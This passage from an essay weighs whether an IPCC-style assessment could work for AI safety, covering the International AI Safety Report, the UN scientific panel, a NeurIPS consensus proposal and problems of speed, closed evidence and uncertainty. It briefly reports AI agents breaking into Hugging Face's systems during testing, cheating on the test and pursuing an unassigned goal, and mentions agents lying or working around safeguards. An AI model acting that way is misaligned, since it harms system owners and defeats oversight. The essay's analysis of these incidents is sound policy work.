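Another difficulty is that the strongest models belong to companies that do not release them. Climate centres also keep control of their models and submit only output to CMIP, in a common format. An AI developer could do the same, and Anthropic has tried part of this internally. Chen and colleagues had one Claude model prepare training data for an early version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. Outsiders can't repeat the run without the early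 version, so they would need a government institute or another trusted tester to run the hidden tests inside the company.

The hardest objection to answer is that alignment has no equivalent of the conservation laws. Energy still has to balance in a world warmer than any climate researchers have measured, but no known law limits how a neural network's behaviour can change as developers make it larger or train it further. Researchers also have no complete list of the ways alignment can fail, which is one reason Navaie does not propose a numerical safety target like aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

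A trend across model sizes would therefore resemble an emergent constraint without a physical explanation. If a technique reduced a fault by 70% in models with 2, 7 and 30 billion parameters, researchers would have a reason to try it on a model with 300 billion, but no sound way to calculate the chance that it would work.

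## Could an IPCC-style assessment work for AI safety?

Shared tests would give alignment researchers comparable results, but officials would still need someone to judge what those results and the rest of the literature support. Two international groups already make such judgments for AI. Governments edit the IPCC's summaries line by line, but neither group lets them do this to its text.

### The International AI Safety Report

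Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report has more than 30 writers, and over 100 experts contributed. It assesses what general-purpose AI systems can do, the risks they pose and how people can manage those risks.

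Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN each nominated a panel member. The panel could give only technical feedback, and the writers decided which comments to accept. The writers can therefore publish a finding that a government dislikes. But no government has agreed to the text, so governments can disown it more easily than an IPCC summary.

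Bengio and colleagues state that their report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any writer or adviser, or any government. Where the future is uncertain, they describe a range of outcomes. For example, they consider it plausible that AI progress could slow by 2030, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

The second edition is narrower than the first. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, and concentrates on risks from the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN panel.

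### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Assembly appointed 40 of them in February 2026, with no more than two from any country. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The panel must report every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI without recommending policies. The UN does not review or approve its findings.

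The panel released its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), less than five months after its members were appointed. A comprehensive assessment is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The members declare broad agreement with the text, but none has to endorse every point. They found that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking.

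The panel also lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs. One study found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel reports both results and suggests that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

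The two assessments are not independent. Bengio leads both, and two members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers on the *International AI Safety Report*. Agreement between the assessments would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups, as it is for climate models that share code.

### The proposal to use a research conference

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus about it. Researchers and companies produce evidence, and he considers the *International AI Safety Report*, which he helped to write, the best example of summarising it. He argues that nobody is forming a consensus, and proposes that NeurIPS, a leading annual AI research conference with more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024, should do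 so.

He reasons that a consensus must be legitimate, which requires experts to take part and join easily, and credible, which requires it to rest on evidence and be free of outside pressure. He thinks NeurIPS has the reach and reputation for both, but that the international AI summits do not, because politics dominates them. In 2023 US Vice President Kamala Harris promised to address the full spectrum of AI risk, and in 2025 her successor, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety.

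From the IPCC, Bommasani takes the open call for nominations, the balance of regions and disciplines, rules on conflicts of interest, and repeated discussion in place of voting. He suggests three inexpensive pilots:

- a standing working group that meets through the year and presents its conclusions at the conference
- a one-year track for papers that survey scientists' views, analyse conflicting results or propose ways to reach agreement
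- public debates on disputed questions, with surveys of researchers before and after the conference

He would start with technical questions that are delaying policy. For example, European law requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them with state-of-the-art methods, but researchers have not agreed which methods those are. They also disagree about whether the computing power used to train a model is a good way to decide which models to regulate. President Biden's administration used this measure when it set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

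The surveys would show how far researchers disagree, but the researchers' opinions are only as good as the evidence behind them, and people who attend a conference are not necessarily experts on biological weapons. Bommasani also acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry, which has an interest in the outcome. He thinks the conference can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. He wrote before the UN panel existed. The panel's mandate to document agreement and disagreement now fills part of the gap he identified, though it relies on 40 people instead of an open community.

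### Speed

An IPCC cycle takes five to seven years or longer. This is tolerable for the physical science, because the Earth warms by only about 0.2°C in seven years at the present rate. The UN panel cites a study that measured certain software tasks by how long they take a person, and found that the length of task leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The table shows how much this length would grow between publications if either rate continued.

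| Time between publications | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 380 times | 33,000 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |

At the faster rate, a system that handles one-hour tasks today would handle tasks that take about 16 working years by the end of a five-year cycle. This is not a forecast, since the trend could break long before then. But an assessor on the IPCC's timetable could not say whether the measure would grow 380-fold or 33,000-fold before the next report.

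The best way to keep an IPCC-style assessment of AI safety current is to publish smaller pieces more often. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), published between the two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, covered technical safeguards and risk management. A proposal from the University of Oxford, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), recommended that each of the UN panel's working groups produce a report, an update six months later and special reports on urgent topics.

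The panel has already tried the last of these. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing. On 21 September the panel published a brief on the incident, as Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports. The brief concluded that the agents had cheated on the test, pursuing a goal their developers never gave them, and that several layers of security had failed. Two months is fast for an international body, but the brief dealt with a single, well-documented event. A shorter timetable also gives reviewers less time to catch errors.

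Some findings also go out of date more slowly than others. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Figures like that need regular updating, but the finding that no method guarantees an agent will follow its instructions will hold until someone develops such a method.

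More frequent reports do not help if the underlying experiments cannot keep up. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. The trial found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make software developers slightly slower. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, some developers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to do their usual tasks without AI.

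### Evidence that companies hold

The IPCC assesses thousands of publications, most of which other scientists can check. The AI literature is large too, with over 25,000 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025, but much of the evidence on the strongest systems is never published in a journal. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the UN panel. They design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

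The *International AI Safety Report* can cite work that has not passed peer review. Bommasani explains that the report's writers judge a source by its originality, its influence and how openly its authors describe their methods, limitations and opposing views. The UN panel also cites preprints and a Google blog post.

Unreviewed sources do not by themselves disqualify an assessment, because the IPCC also uses government and company reports. The IPCC published a false claim about the Himalayan glaciers because nobody traced such a source to its origin, which any glaciologist could have done. But an outsider who doubts an AI company's test result often cannot repeat the test, because the company controls the model and sometimes the questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition, which let them correct mistakes about their own systems but did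 not give anyone else access to those systems.

Independent testers could supply part of the missing evidence, and joint tests by government institutes are a start. The UN panel notes that outsiders can check some methods of detecting dishonesty in closed models only if trusted evaluators get deeper access. Until then, assessors can at least separate findings that outsiders have confirmed from those that only the developer has reported.

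### Disagreement about the risks themselves

Climate researchers' agreement about radiation gives them a common basis for debating clouds. AI researchers have no such common theory, and they disagree about which dangers are real. Bommasani notes that some experts expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027, while others regard it as an important but normal technology. Global warming can also be measured objectively, unlike AI capabilities and especially AI risks, as Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out.

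Comments by the UN panel's own members show the difficulty. At an event in September, Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the panel, said that investing in fear was "not that helpful" when asked about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone within the decade. Bengio told the same audience that scientists should separate what they know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and that experts still disagree about the extrapolations (The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*).

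Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached consensus through sustained work. This overstates the parallel, because scientists already agreed on the basic physics of warming before the IPCC existed, and the Charney panel had given its range for climate sensitivity nine years earlier. The IPCC's history is better evidence that an assessment can record and refine agreement than that it can create agreement.

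His stronger reply is that people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree on how to investigate it. For example, experts dispute how much danger open-weight models add, but the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found broad agreement that the right quantity to study is the extra risk compared with what people could do without these models. Equilibrium climate sensitivity gave climate researchers a roughly similar shared quantity, although nobody has yet found a way to calculate the extra risk from known laws.

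An assessment limited to findings that experts agree on could also omit the extreme risks that led governments to commission it. Bommasani accepts Michael Oppenheimer's criticism that the IPCC's search for consensus can obscure extreme outcomes, and adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

### Words for uncertainty

The IPCC handles part of this problem with defined terms for likelihood and confidence. Bengio and colleagues and the UN panel do not define such terms where they explain their methods. When the panel warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", one reader could take that to mean a 1% chance and another a 40% chance.

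Calling three different futures plausible has a similar weakness. The statement will be right whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, so nobody can check later whether the authors were overconfident. Moss and Schneider warned IPCC authors about this kind of vagueness in 2000. The 2026 edition moves somewhat towards more precise statements by drawing on scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

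Assigning a probability to every risk would be worse than assigning none, because most of the numbers would have little evidence behind them. The IPCC's guidance lets authors rate only the evidence and the agreement in such cases. Doing the same for AI would show readers how well supported each claim is. An assessor might rate the claim that present agents sometimes break their instructions as having robust evidence and high agreement, and the claim that future agents will escape human control as having limited evidence and low agreement.

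### Governments

Governments have delayed the IPCC's seventh assessment by failing to agree on its dates, and an AI body they controlled in the same way could stall too. The UN's AI panel is better protected because the General Assembly can decide by majority. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved the panel's membership by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, those two countries could have blocked the decision.

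Governments still have other ways to influence the panel. They barred it from covering military AI, so it also leaves out the misuse of chemical and biological technologies where that concerns the military. The members' terms end in February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, so governments will have another chance to influence who serves on it.

American opposition matters more than its two votes suggest, because American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models that the UN panel counted for 2025, and the country held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. The United States is also not among the 29 countries that nominated advisers for the *International AI Safety Report*. Both assessments can publish without US consent, but neither can require American companies to hand over test results.

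A scientific conference would avoid diplomatic vetoes but would have closer ties to the industry. Having several assessments also gives some protection, since a government that blocks one does not stop the others. Bommasani worries, however, that separate efforts to form a consensus may fragment it.

### A useful consensus on weaker evidence

Cotra thinks the evidence on AI risk will almost certainly never be as strong as the evidence that greenhouse gases warm the planet. She compares science to a court, which excludes some informative evidence so that people with different biases can trust the verdict. These strict standards make science slow. By her count, about 80 years passed between Arrhenius's estimate of warming and anything like a scientific consensus on it, and she thinks a similar delay could be fatal with AI.

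She still thinks researchers may agree on enough in time to justify serious technical standards. Events have settled some old disputes. Researchers used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision, and developers have now done all three. The public can also see thousands of examples of agents lying, cheating or working around safeguards. Rapid progress shortens the time for research, but it also produces new evidence quickly.

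Her argument is more convincing for standards than for forecasts, because people can support the same precaution for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outside safety test prevents one in ten serious accidents and costs 0.05% of the damage such an accident would cause. An expert who puts the chance of an accident at 20% expects the test to save 2% of the damage, while one who puts it at 1% expects it to save 0.1%. Both savings exceed the cost, so both experts should want the test, although their estimates differ by a factor of 20.

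An expert who puts the chance of an accident at 0.1% would reject the test as too expensive, because the expected saving is only 0.01% of the damage. The first two experts could also disagree about a more expensive precaution. A pause in training that prevented half of all accidents but cost 5% of the damage would be worth it at a 20% chance and not at 1%, so they would have to settle their disagreement about the risk before they could agree on the pause.
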